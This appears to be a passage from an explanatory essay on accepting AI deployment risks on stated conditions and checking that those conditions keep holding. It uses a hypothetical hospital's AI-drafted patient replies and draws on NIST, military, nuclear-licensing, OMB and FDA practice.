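# Accepting AI deployment risks on conditions, and checking that the conditions still hold

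## What it means to accept a risk on conditions

Organisations that deploy an AI system almost always accept some risk, because removing all of it would mean not using the system. Someone with authority judges the remaining risk tolerable and lets the system run. That judgement depends on the safeguards working, the model being the one the organisation tested, and people using it for the purposes named beforehand. If any of these conditions stops holding, the judgement loses its basis, even if nobody notices. Computer security, weapons engineering and nuclear licensing have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI developers now borrow from them.

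At a hypothetical hospital network, a vendor's language model drafts about 40,000 replies a month to messages that patients send through an online portal. A nurse reads each draft, edits it where necessary and approves it before the portal sends it. The volume is realistic. One American health system that uses AI-suggested replies receives more than 5 million patient messages a year, according to WashU IT, the computing department of Washington University in St. Louis.

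The risk is that the model drafts something dangerous (a wrong dose, or reassurance for someone who should go to an emergency department) and the nurse approves it. Biro and colleagues tested a similar situation in 2025. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PC Med Project, describes how 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe. A simulation with physicians does not show how often nurses at work would miss errors, but it makes a rate near zero hard to believe.

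The size of the risk depends on two shares. Let *d* be the share of drafts that are dangerous and *m* the share of dangerous drafts that nurses approve anyway. With 480,000 drafts a year,

$$\text{dangerous messages sent per year} = 480{,}000 \times d \times m$$

Suppose the hospital's own tests put *d* at 1 in 10,000 and *m* at 1 in 10. The model then writes 48 dangerous drafts a year, and about five reach patients. Nurses who write every reply unaided make mistakes too, and late answers do harm of their own, so the network's chief medical officer might reasonably decide to go ahead. She signs a document that names the risk and lists what has to stay true:

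- A nurse reads every draft before approving it.
- The model is the version the hospital tested.
- The model drafts replies to routine messages only.
- The vendor's filter, which pulls urgent messages out of the queue for a person to answer, is running.

The five messages a year are the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the hospital has applied its safeguards. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines *residual risk* in nearly the same way. The chief medical officer's decision is a *risk acceptance*, a recorded decision to proceed despite a named residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. The document she signs is the *acceptance record*, which contains the risk, her name, the conditions, the checks and an expiry date. Each item on her list is a *condition*, a statement that must stay true for the acceptance to remain valid.

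A *check* is a scheduled or continuous measurement of whether a condition still holds. For the model version, a script could compare the identifier that arrives with each draft against the one in the acceptance record. A *trigger* is an observation, chosen in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action such as review, restriction or shutdown. For example, a different identifier could oblige the hospital to switch drafting off until someone has tested the new version. A *lapse* is the state in which a condition no longer holds, and it is *silent* when the people relying on the condition do not know. If the vendor swaps the model overnight and the nurses see the same screen in the morning, the lapse is silent.

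A lapse and a harm can each occur without the other. If an attentive nurse misses a dangerous draft while every condition holds, the miss is part of the risk the hospital accepted. If the vendor has swapped the model, the hospital is running a system whose risk nobody has accepted, even if every message so far has been fine.

### Acceptance, mitigation, transfer and exceptions

Mitigating a risk makes it smaller, while accepting it leaves it unchanged and establishes who has decided to live with it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which US federal agencies use to approve computer systems, treats the two as different responses to the same finding. If an agency mitigates a weakness, it tracks the planned repair, and assessors then retest the control. If it accepts the weakness, it keeps it on file and watches for changes in the threat, vulnerability,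 likelihood or impact. NIST adds that some risk remains whichever response the agency chooses.

In practice, most decisions contain both. The hospital installs the urgent-message filter and accepts the remaining risk. That acceptance depends on every safeguard the hospital counted when it estimated that risk. The figure of five messages a year holds only if the filter works and nurses read the drafts. The nurses' reading matters a good deal because clinicians in real hospital pilots almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

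Transferring a risk moves the cost of a harm to someone else. The hospital could buy insurance, or negotiate a contract that makes the vendor pay if a patient sues. Either may be sensible, but neither protects patients from a wrong dose, and the chief medical officer still has to decide whether to accept the danger to them.

Granting an exception to a rule is different from accepting a risk. A California law, AB 3030, provides an example close to the hospital's case. Since January 2025, it has required health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and tell patients how to reach a person. They are exempt if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). A California hospital with nurse review can therefore omit the disclaimer, but the exemption doesn't change how dangerous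 the drafts are. A hospital that printed the disclaimer on every message would comply with the rule and still carry the risk. The exemption's condition is nearly the same as the first one on the chief medical officer's list, so a nurse who approves drafts without reading them undermines both the legal exemption and the risk acceptance.

Government computing has long made this distinction. The National Bureau of Standards' 1983 *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* includes a sample letter for recommending that an official approve a system. The letter has separate places for exceptions to the certification, restrictions on operation and corrective actions. Whoever signs it recommends approval after weighing the "remaining residual risks" against operational need.

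### Assumptions, conditions and commitments

Suppose the hospital's paperwork contains the sentence "A nurse reviews every draft." It could be there for any of three reasons.

While estimating *m*, an analyst may have written the sentence as an *assumption*, something the decision-makers take to be true. If it is false, the estimate is wrong, but nobody has undertaken to check. The chief medical officer may have written it as a *condition*, in which case the acceptance stops being valid once the sentence is false, and somebody has to keep checking whether it is true. Or the director of nursing may have written it as a *commitment*, something the organisation promises to do. If nurses stop reviewing drafts, the director has broken a promise, and the consequences depend on what the hospital promised and to whom.

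The wording can be identical in all three cases, and people use "reviews", "will review" and "must review" interchangeably, so the verb form is a poor guide. It's more useful to ask what happens if the sentence turns out to be false, and who is responsible for finding that out. If the document specifies neither, the sentence is in effect an assumption, whatever its author intended.

The hospital can keep a commitment while the condition it supports fails. For example, it can roster enough nurses, as promised, while the nurses, pressed for time, approve drafts they have not read. There are also conditions the hospital cannot promise to meet, because only the vendor decides whether the model stays the same. A contract clause in which the vendor promises notice of any change is useful, but it is the vendor's commitment, and the hospital would still want to check the version identifier.

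Writing about advanced AI mixes these categories too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches the argument a developer might make that a highly capable model is safe enough to release. It includes an entry for "assumptions", which it explains as the conditions under which the argument holds. One example, a fairly good condition with a trigger, allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and requires a new argument once that allowance runs out. Elsewhere, the sketch says that an AI assistant will monitor activity and flag suspected misuse to staff. A reader cannot tell whether the developer is describing the system, relying on the monitoring, or promising to keep it up. This ambiguity is harmless in an illustration, but in a signed document it would leave unclear what should happen if the monitor stops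 working.

### Where the practice comes from

Nuclear licensing is the strictest form of conditional acceptance. Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence, and the regulator can attach conditions to it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* cites the standard condition that requires an operator to produce an adequate safety case and identify the "conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". American reactor licences also come with conditions and technical specifications. These include "limiting conditions for operation", which set the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant can run safely. If a reactor falls below one, the operator must shut it down or follow a remedy that the specifications already permit, according to the eCFR, the online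 edition of US federal regulations. Because the same rule sets both the condition and the required response, the operator does not have to work out under pressure how to respond to a failure.

System safety engineering developed around weapons. The US military published the first edition of its standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969. A later edition, *MIL-STD-882D*, required programmes to report residual mishap risk to the appropriate authority, who had to accept it. The 2012 edition dropped the phrase "residual risk" because Department of Defense policy now required officials to accept a risk before anyone was exposed to the hazard, as slides from the NDIA, a defence industry association, explain. *Accept risk and document*, from AcqNotes, reproduces this clause and a second requirement, that an official must give a new acceptance of the revised risk if accident reports or user feedback later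 show that a hazard is more or less serious than the engineers thought.

Security authorisation is the closest precedent for what the hospital is doing. In its 1983 guideline, the National Bureau of Standards separated *certification*, a technical evaluation of a system, from *accreditation*, in which a manager approves the system for operation and takes responsibility for it. The Bureau, now called NIST, replaced that guideline with the document that became its Risk Management Framework. Under the current version, a senior official who approves a system also states the terms and conditions of the approval and, normally, the date it ends.

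AI developers have adopted one of these instruments and added two. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues trace it to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. Presenting a safety case to a decision-maker is not the same as accepting the risk, and a system that is "safe enough" still carries some risk that someone must accept. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. A developer who successfully argued that its model fell below that threshold would still be asking someone to accept the remaining risk.

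A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from all its models. It usually names dangerous capabilities and the level at which each would require stronger safeguards. A *risk report* is a developer's published assessment of the risks of its current models and safeguards. The hospital would write none of these documents, but it may well depend on them if its vendor built the drafting tool on a large developer's model.

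### Decided once, while the system keeps changing

The chief medical officer accepts the risk of the system as it is on the day she signs. Nearly everything she relied on can change afterwards.

The model and its instructions change. In a 2026 talk, Ray Snider, a nursing executive at Emory Healthcare, listed model upgrades among the things to consider when introducing AI-drafted replies, along with training and attestation for the staff who use them. Users' behaviour changes too, sometimes because the software has changed. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which followed 75 health professionals in a New York health system for less than a year, refinements to the prompt raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. A risk estimate made at the start of that period would have been based on different drafts and more sceptical readers.

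These changes interact, and an improvement in one place can hide a deterioration in another. If the hospital's vendor ships a better model, the share of dangerous drafts might halve to 1 in 20,000. But if the nurses grow used to good drafts and read them faster, the share of dangerous drafts they miss, *m*, might rise from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10. The model would then write 24 dangerous drafts a year instead of 48, and anyone monitoring only its quality would report that the risk had halved, even though about ten dangerous drafts would reach patients instead of five. These numbers are made up, although a miss rate of 4 in 10 would be broadly in line with what Biro and colleagues found.

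Even if the hospital froze the software and the staff never changed their habits, the tests available to it would change. In July 2026 Dartmouth researchers presented a study based on 146,000 portal messages, in which drafts from several leading models often introduced errors and failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, according to C4TBH's summary, *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. A hospital that ran a comparable test on its own drafts might find that *d* had been higher than 1 in 10,000 all along. The chief medical officer would then have accepted a smaller risk than her patients actually faced.

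The National Bureau of Standards recognized most of this in 1983, when it told agencies that approvals "are not permanent" and listed what should reopen one: changes to the system, changes in requirements, a serious violation, an audit finding, or the passage of time. It included the passage of time because people would disagree about whether the other changes were big enough to matter. It also warned agencies re-examining a system not to presume that their earlier security assumptions still held. But an agency in 1983 generally controlled its own software and could send each change through a review board, while the hospital rents its model from a vendor that can replace it overnight.

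## Deciding which risks may be accepted, by whom and until when

Because the vendor can replace the model overnight, the chief medical officer needs a record that still shows months later what she agreed to and why. How clear that record is depends on what she decides before signing: how narrowly to define the risk, how to estimate it, which alternatives to reject, who signs, and when the acceptance expires.

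### Naming the risk and estimating its size

Nothing that happens at the hospital could disprove a common risk statement such as "The AI may produce inaccurate output." A narrower statement that could be disproved is that about five patients a year will receive a message, drafted by the model and approved by a nurse, that contains a dangerous dose or wrongly reassures someone who needs urgent care. At that rate, the hospital should expect one or two such messages in three months, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 500. Six would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

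Naming a risk narrowly also limits what the signature covers. By accepting the risk of wrong doses, the chief medical officer hasn't accepted the risk that a draft reveals another patient's details.

The record should show the evidence beside the estimate, because a small test can support only a weak claim. If reviewers read *n* drafts and find none dangerous, the true share of dangerous drafts could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After a clean test of 1,000 drafts, the true share could therefore be as high as 3 in 1,000. If nurses missed 1 in 10 of those, 144 dangerous messages a year would reach patients instead of five. To rule out a share above 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need to test about 30,000 drafts and find none dangerous. The miss rate is uncertain too. If nurses missed 40% of dangerous drafts, roughly the rate found in the simulation with primary care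 physicians, 19 a year would reach patients instead of five. The record can give five as the best estimate, but it should also include how much higher the figure could be.

She should then list the alternatives she rejected. The hospital could do without the tool, start in one clinic, ask a second nurse to read some drafts, or exclude medication questions. Suppose medication questions make up a tenth of the messages but produce half of the dangerous drafts. Excluding them would halve the risk and give up only about a tenth of the time saved, so she would need a good reason to accept the whole risk. The list is also useful later, because an option she rejected in January may be the obvious fallback if a condition fails in June.

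### The authorising official

In the US Risk Management Framework, NIST allows only one person, the *authorising official*, to accept the risk of running a system. A representative may help analyse the risk, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept it. Authorising officials also cannot approve systems they own. At the hospital, this would rule out the director who runs the portal project and wants it to succeed.

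The official bases the decision on an authorisation package, which contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, a plan for fixing known weaknesses and a summary. The system's owner may add a rebuttal to the assessors' findings but may not change them. If an outside provider runs some of the safeguards, the organisation has to make sure the provider supplies the information the official needs. The hospital therefore needs test results for the vendor's urgent-message filter before anyone signs. Without them, the chief medical officer shouldn't count the filter as a safeguard when she estimates the risk.

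The official can refuse the system or approve it with terms and conditions, such as limiting it to four clinics and messages in English. The system's owner acknowledges these terms and puts them into effect. NIST then expects the official to keep verifying that the owner follows them.

The *plan of action and milestones* lists the tasks for fixing weaknesses, the resources those tasks need and the dates by which staff should finish them. Suppose the portal does not record how long a nurse has a draft open. If the hospital intends to add this by March, the work goes into the plan. If the chief medical officer decides to accept the weakness instead, NIST no longer requires an entry. When deadlines slip, the two cases become harder to tell apart. If the March repair is still unfinished in September, the weakness has lasted six months longer than the chief medical officer agreed to.

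### Matching the signer's rank to the risk

The US military makes the rank of the person who accepts a risk depend on how large the risk is. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* grades each hazard by severity and probability. "Catastrophic" covers death or permanent total disability, "critical" covers permanent partial disability or injuries that put at least three people in hospital, "marginal" covers injuries that cost working days, and "negligible" covers anything milder. Each category also has limits for financial and environmental damage. A matrix then gives the level of risk:

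| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether.

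Under Department of Defense policy, a programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks to the component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a military service or agency. According to the text AcqNotes quotes, a representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Each acceptance covers a particular configuration and way of operating, so one hazard may need several acceptances over a system's life.

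To place the hospital in the matrix, suppose that 1 in 50 of the dangerous messages that reach patients kills or permanently disables someone. That would be one such outcome in ten years, or about a 40% chance of at least one during a system's five-year life. The severity is catastrophic. The standard's wording defines an event likely to happen sometime in an item's life as "occasional", but its example figures would make a 40% chance "frequent". The risk is High at either probability level.

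If an analyst instead calculates the probability per message, it is about 2 in 10 million, which falls in the "improbable" row of the example figures. The risk becomes Medium and a programme manager could accept it, although the danger to patients has not changed. The standard describes probability over the life of an item, which favours the first calculation, but anyone adapting the matrix should choose the unit of exposure before seeing the result. In an airworthiness bulletin, the US Air Force asks assessors to document their rationale and consider the numerical range even when they choose a probability level by judgement.

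If the hospital used the military's scale, the chief medical officer might have to send this decision to the chief executive or the board. The same would apply to the head of almost any clinical service, since a death in five years is not rare in medicine. The standard allows an organisation to tailor the matrix with formal approval, and a hospital probably should.

The matrix has a worse problem with very large accidents, because its severity scale stops at a single death. Assessed over five years, a risk at Buhl and colleagues' threshold for events that kill a thousand people or more would count as catastrophic and improbable. The matrix rates that combination Medium, so a programme manager could accept it. An AI developer that adopted the matrix would need to add columns for more severe accidents.

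### Choosing the expiry date

A time-limited authorisation ends on a date that the official sets. American agencies typically allow up to three years. NIST lets an organisation drop the end date if its monitoring is robust and mature enough to keep the official informed about the system's risks and safeguards. This is called *ongoing authorisation*. The official still reviews the evidence at set intervals and decides each time whether the risk remains acceptable.

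Ongoing authorisation has some appeal for AI because the software changes so often, but the hospital can monitor some things much better than others. A script can detect a new model version within minutes, while a decline in the nurses' attention may not show up in any log. The chief medical officer should therefore keep an end date on the authorisation until the hospital regularly measures the nurses' miss rate.

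The date matters most for changes that the checks would miss. Suppose such a change raises the yearly number of dangerous messages from *r* to *r′*, and it is equally likely to happen at any time before the acceptance expires after *T* years. If the review at expiry finds it, then on average

$$\text{extra dangerous messages} = (r' - r) \times \frac{T}{2}$$

If nurses began missing 40% of dangerous drafts instead of 10%, about 14 more dangerous messages would get through each year. If that change came halfway through the acceptance period, about 14 extra messages would get through before the review under a two-year acceptance, and three or four under a six-month one. The chief medical officer can weigh that difference against the cost of three more reviews over two years. She should choose a shorter period for a new tool, whose failures nobody has seen yet, and she might extend it after a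 few reviews have found no problems.

Drafting should switch off on the expiry date unless she signs again. Otherwise the date is only a reminder, and even a real deadline loses its value if people keep renewing the acceptance without looking at new evidence.

### Waivers for high-impact AI in the US government

The White House budget office (OMB) applies similar ideas to federal agencies' use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB memo M-25-21, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deployment, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk receives any comments and signs. If a use does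 not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a specific application or component. OMB requires the officer to first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time. Agencies track waivers centrally, publish summaries of them, and reassess them after significant changes in the conditions or context of use. They also report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver.

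OMB controls waivers of its rules more tightly than risk acceptance. Chief AI officers cannot delegate decisions on waivers, but agencies are to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the outcome of the work, but it offers no scale like the military's for matching their rank to the level of risk. Accepting the risk of an AI use is also separate from authorising the underlying computer system, so one tool may need both.

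Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons learned in documents, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact. The department had also reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from all the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

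Those reclassifications may well be right, since a records system doesn't sound very dangerous. Still, reclassifying a use is an easier way to avoid the requirements than getting a waiver, because it removes them all at once and involves no annual certification. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and that by September its inspector general wanted better classifications. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Yet OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for pre-employment screening.

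A federal hospital would face the same question with drafted replies. OMB presumes that AI used for diagnosis or treatment is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. A nurse who reads and corrects each draft can plausibly say that her own judgement is the basis, but if she approves drafts unread, the basis is the model's output. The classification, like the risk estimate, would depend on whether nurses review the drafts, so the hospital's use of AI could become high-impact without any change to the software.

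A newer dispute concerns the Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the department's privacy and civil rights staff need not review a waiver, that the officer need not tell Congress or the public, and that the waiver never has to expire. He said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's annual certification and reporting should still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's minimum practices. Bowman's objection is therefore strongest for rules that come only from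 the department. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no successor up to late June 2026, and Wilkinson still describes the Homeland Security directive in October as partly following M-25-21.

### Accepting a risk that falls on other people

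Any wrong dose will go to the chief medical officer's patients rather than to her, and most of those patients will never see the acceptance record. An AI developer is even further removed from the people at risk, because a misused model can hurt people who have never used it or heard of the company.

One view is that a developer has no right to accept such a risk, because it collects the revenue while other people bear much of the harm. Liability only partly corrects this, because a company can lose no more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would cost other people far more. A developer acting in its own interest would therefore accept more risk than the public would.

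The usual reply is that nearly every useful activity, such as driving or running a chemical plant, puts strangers at risk, and nobody could get consent from everyone affected. If consent were necessary, hospitals couldn't run ambulances. Societies rely instead on laws, licences and courts, and a company that stays within them may decide for itself which risks to accept.

This reply is right about consent, but it assumes that someone outside the company has set a limit on risk. A nuclear operator works under a licence whose conditions a regulator can enforce. A weapons programme needs the users' representative to agree to its larger risks, though that person represents the operators, not nearby civilians. Without an outside limit, a developer's signature does little more than establish who is responsible inside the company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers define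 their own criteria for acceptable risk, which makes the limit explicit but still leaves the developer to propose it.

The hospital's position is easier to defend because the people who bear the risk also get faster answers, can telephone instead, and have medical regulators and courts to protect them. The chief medical officer could strengthen that position by telling patients about the drafts and asking a patient representative to comment before she signs. A developer can consult too, but would struggle to find anyone who could speak for everyone its model might affect.

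### Marginal risk and total risk

The size of a risk also depends on what one compares it with. *Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to what people would face without it. *Absolute risk* is the total risk associated with the system, whatever the alternative. If nurses who wrote every reply unaided would send eight dangerous messages a year, the tool's five would be three fewer, but if they would send two, the tool would add three. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to use the tool.

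It becomes contentious when the alternative is somebody else's AI system. Suppose ten developers each offer a model that could help a criminal group to carry out an attack, and any one of the models would be enough. The chance of an attack is 1% a year if at least one is available, and zero if none is. The marginal risk of a single developer's model is

$$R(\text{all ten models}) - R(\text{the other nine}) = 1\% - 1\% = 0$$

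Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, although together they have created the whole 1%. In another case, each of ten models has its own 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster through a malfunction. The total is again about 1%, and each developer can call its share small. Critics of marginal risk point out that no one's acceptance record includes the total risk to the public in either case.

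Defenders answer that a developer controls only its own model. In the attack example, withdrawing that model would protect nobody, and the developer's customers might move to a less careful competitor. Defenders add that a single developer cannot act on a ceiling on the total, because it does not know how many others will release models or what share of the total it may use.

That is a good argument about what one developer can achieve alone when the other models have already been released. It is much weaker when those releases are only expected, because ten developers could each justify a release by predicting the other nine, and their releases would then make the predictions true. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a long series of small, acceptable increases in risk can reach a total that nobody would have accepted at the start.

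Even when a marginal-risk argument is sound, the acceptance depends on what other companies do. If the nine competitors withdrew their models or added effective safeguards, the remaining developer's marginal risk would rise from zero to 1% without any change to its own model. A developer that relies on this comparison should therefore record, as a condition of acceptance, that comparable models remain available with safeguards no better than its own, and check that condition like any other. It should also record the absolute risk, because a regulator would need that figure to add up the risks from several developers.

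NIST addresses how separately accepted risks add up within one organisation. Before authorising a system, an official must consult a senior executive responsible for risk across the organisation, because systems depend on each other and officials who approve them separately can miss their combined effect. The AI industry has no equivalent executive. Only governments could do that job for all developers, and they would need absolute risk estimates from each one.

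## Writing a condition so that someone can check it

A developer might accept a risk on condition that "comparable models remain available with safeguards no better than ours". Nobody can check this condition, because it doesn't specify which models are comparable, how to rank different companies' safeguards, or who would rank them. The first item on the chief medical officer's list, "A nurse reads every draft before approving it", has a similar gap, because nobody can tell from the portal whether the nurse read a draft or only glanced at it.

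Someone has to settle seven things to make a condition checkable. The table shows them for Millstone Unit 2, a nuclear reactor on the Connecticut coast that uses sea water to cool its safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved this version in *Issuance of Amendment Relating to the Technical Specifications* (1998). The entries for owner and missing data follow the NRC's general rules.

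| Part | What the author has to settle | Millstone Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What to measure | Temperature of the water from Long Island Sound |
| Limit | Where "true" ends and "false" begins | 75°F or lower |
| Source | Where the data come from | Control-room readings up to 70°F, instruments on the plant's own pipes above that |
| Interval | How often to look | Every 24 hours, or every 6 hours above 70°F |
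| Owner | Who decides whether the condition holds | A senior licensed operator on shift |
| Action and deadline | What happens on failure, and by when | Hot standby within 6 hours, cold shutdown within the next 30 |
| Missing data | What to presume if nobody has looked | The condition has failed, unless someone does the check within a grace period |

In hot standby the reactor has stopped but is still hot, and in cold shutdown it has cooled. The one-line limit requires the water supply to be "OPERABLE with a water temperature of less than or equal to 75°F".

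The source of the data caused the most trouble. The original wording of the plant's licence, from 1990, required staff to use the average temperature at the water intake, but the intake had only one thermometer, so nobody could meet the requirement as written. Staff had been using other instruments that measured the water well enough, so the plant was probably no less safe. The company did not report the problem until December 1996, and the NRC changed the wording in February 1998, after the requirement had been in the licence for more than seven years.

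### Technical specifications for nuclear reactors

Millstone's water limit is one of the plant's *technical specifications*, the operating rules in its licence. They come from the plant's safety analysis, and federal regulations determine which items need one. According to the eCFR, a plant needs a limiting condition for:

- instruments that detect serious deterioration in the barrier around the reactor's coolant
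- any value, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point
- equipment that has to work to limit the damage from those accidents
- anything else that experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public health and safety.

The item about starting points is the most useful for AI because it turns an analyst's assumptions into conditions. Under the NRC's standard, each of the three numbers behind the hospital's estimate (the drafts per year, the share that are dangerous and the miss rate) would need its own condition.

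The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, revised in 2021, include an example about the air temperature inside the containment building. The *limiting condition for operation* is that the average temperature is 120°F or lower, though a plant may have a different figure. If the air is hotter, the *required action* is to bring the temperature back within the limit, and the *completion time* is eight hours. Operators who miss that deadline then have six hours to reach hot standby and 36 to reach cold shutdown. The *surveillance requirement* is to check the temperature every 24 hours.

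Completion times vary with the danger. Operators have five minutes to correct excessive coolant pressure in a reactor that has already stopped, and 15 minutes to start adding boron if the margin keeping it shut down is too small. In one of the NRC's examples, they have seven days to repair a broken pump while a second pump still works.

The clock normally starts when a senior operator determines that the condition is not met, which may be long after it failed. The interval between checks therefore matters as much as the deadline. The NRC also lets operators stretch most regular intervals by 25%. If the containment air passed its limit just after a check and nobody could cool it, the reactor could run for

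$$1.25 \times 24 + 8 + 6 = 44 \text{ hours}$$

before it had to be in hot standby. The hospital can do the same sum for each of its conditions, and the answer is sometimes uncomfortable.

The NRC also provides a default, since no author can foresee every failure. If a condition fails and none of the listed actions fits, operators must begin shutting down within an hour and reach hot standby within seven. An acceptance record for an AI system could easily include a default too. The NRC's newer Part 53 reactor rules, also in the eCFR, still combine limiting conditions, remedial actions and surveillance.

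### When nobody has done the check

The NRC distinguishes between *performing* a check and *meeting* it. If operators know that a valve has jammed, the plant fails the valve's monthly test immediately, even if the next test is three weeks away. A hospital that adopted this rule would have to treat its condition as failed as soon as nurses reported that the portal was sending drafts nobody had opened, without waiting for the next audit.

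A missed check is harder to handle because nobody knows whether the condition holds. Before 1987, a missed check could force a plant to shut down even though its equipment was fine. In *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), NRC staff called it "overly conservative" to presume that the equipment had failed, since the vast majority of checks show that it works. They proposed allowing up to 24 hours to do the missed check. In *Missed Surveillance Requirements*, the industry group TSTF later asked for more time, and the current standard allows 24 hours or one full interval between checks, whichever is longer. Operators must reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and they must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours. If they miss the new deadline, or the equipment fails, they must immediately declare that the condition has failed.

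These allowances are fairly generous. With the 25% extension, a check due every 31 days can be done almost 39 days after the last one. If staff then notice that they have missed it, they may have another 31 days, so about 70 days can pass between checks.

The hospital has less reason to be lenient about a gap in its checks, because the NRC's argument depends on a long history of equipment passing its tests, and a new drafting tool has no such history. The hospital's response should also depend on why the gap occurred. If a reviewer is late with a form, the hospital learns little about the drafts from the delay. But if the version identifier disappears from incoming drafts, the vendor has quite possibly changed something, and the hospital should treat the model as changed until someone finds out whether it was.

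Whoever writes the condition also has to decide whether inconclusive data count as a pass. Suppose the limit is 1 dangerous draft in 1,000 and reviewers read 3,000 drafts. If the condition is presumed to hold until the data disprove it, reviewers would need to find about seven dangerous drafts to disprove it at the usual 95% standard. If the data have to prove that it holds, even one dangerous draft leaves it unproven. Finding between one and six would therefore pass under the first wording and fail under the second. For a tool that could hurt patients, the hospital should have to prove that the condition holds.

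### Accepting changes in advance

A rule that stops the tool whenever the model changes is easy to check but disruptive if the vendor updates often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices with the *predetermined change control plan*. Before the FDA authorises a device, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, in *§ 360e–4. Predetermined change control plans for devices*.

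The FDA's current advice on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, give the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their impact. The methods make up the *modification protocol*, which in the FDA's outline covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The changes should be specific enough to verify (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), and the manufacturer tests each one against acceptance criteria set beforehand (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). Healthcare Dive reports that changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

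The law protects against gradual decline. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they may compare theirs only with the version that the FDA cleared before those changes, according to the text on govinfo. The hospital should similarly compare every new model with the one it originally tested. If each version were allowed to be 10% worse than the one before, seven updates could all pass and still nearly double the share of dangerous drafts.

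The chief medical officer could write a small plan of this kind whether or not the FDA would regard the drafting tool as a medical device. Under the plan, the vendor could substitute a newer version of the same model for the same task. Before any nurse saw the new version's drafts, reviewers would run it on 3,000 stored messages, and the hospital would switch to it only if they found no dangerous replies. Any other change, such as drafting in another language or sending replies without a nurse, would need a new signature.

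The plan has two weaknesses. It works only if the vendor keeps the old version available during the test, whereas a device manufacturer controls its own updates. It also tests the model without the nurses, who may read a better model's drafts less carefully.

### What conditions are about

Conditions for an AI deployment fall into seven groups by subject. A script alone can check some of them, but others need a person who understands the system.

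| Subject | Example at the hospital | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model is the one the hospital tested | By machine, on every draft |
| Safeguards | The urgent-message filter is running and catches urgent messages | By machine for "running", by judgement for "catches" |
| Users and uses | The patients are adults | Mostly by machine |
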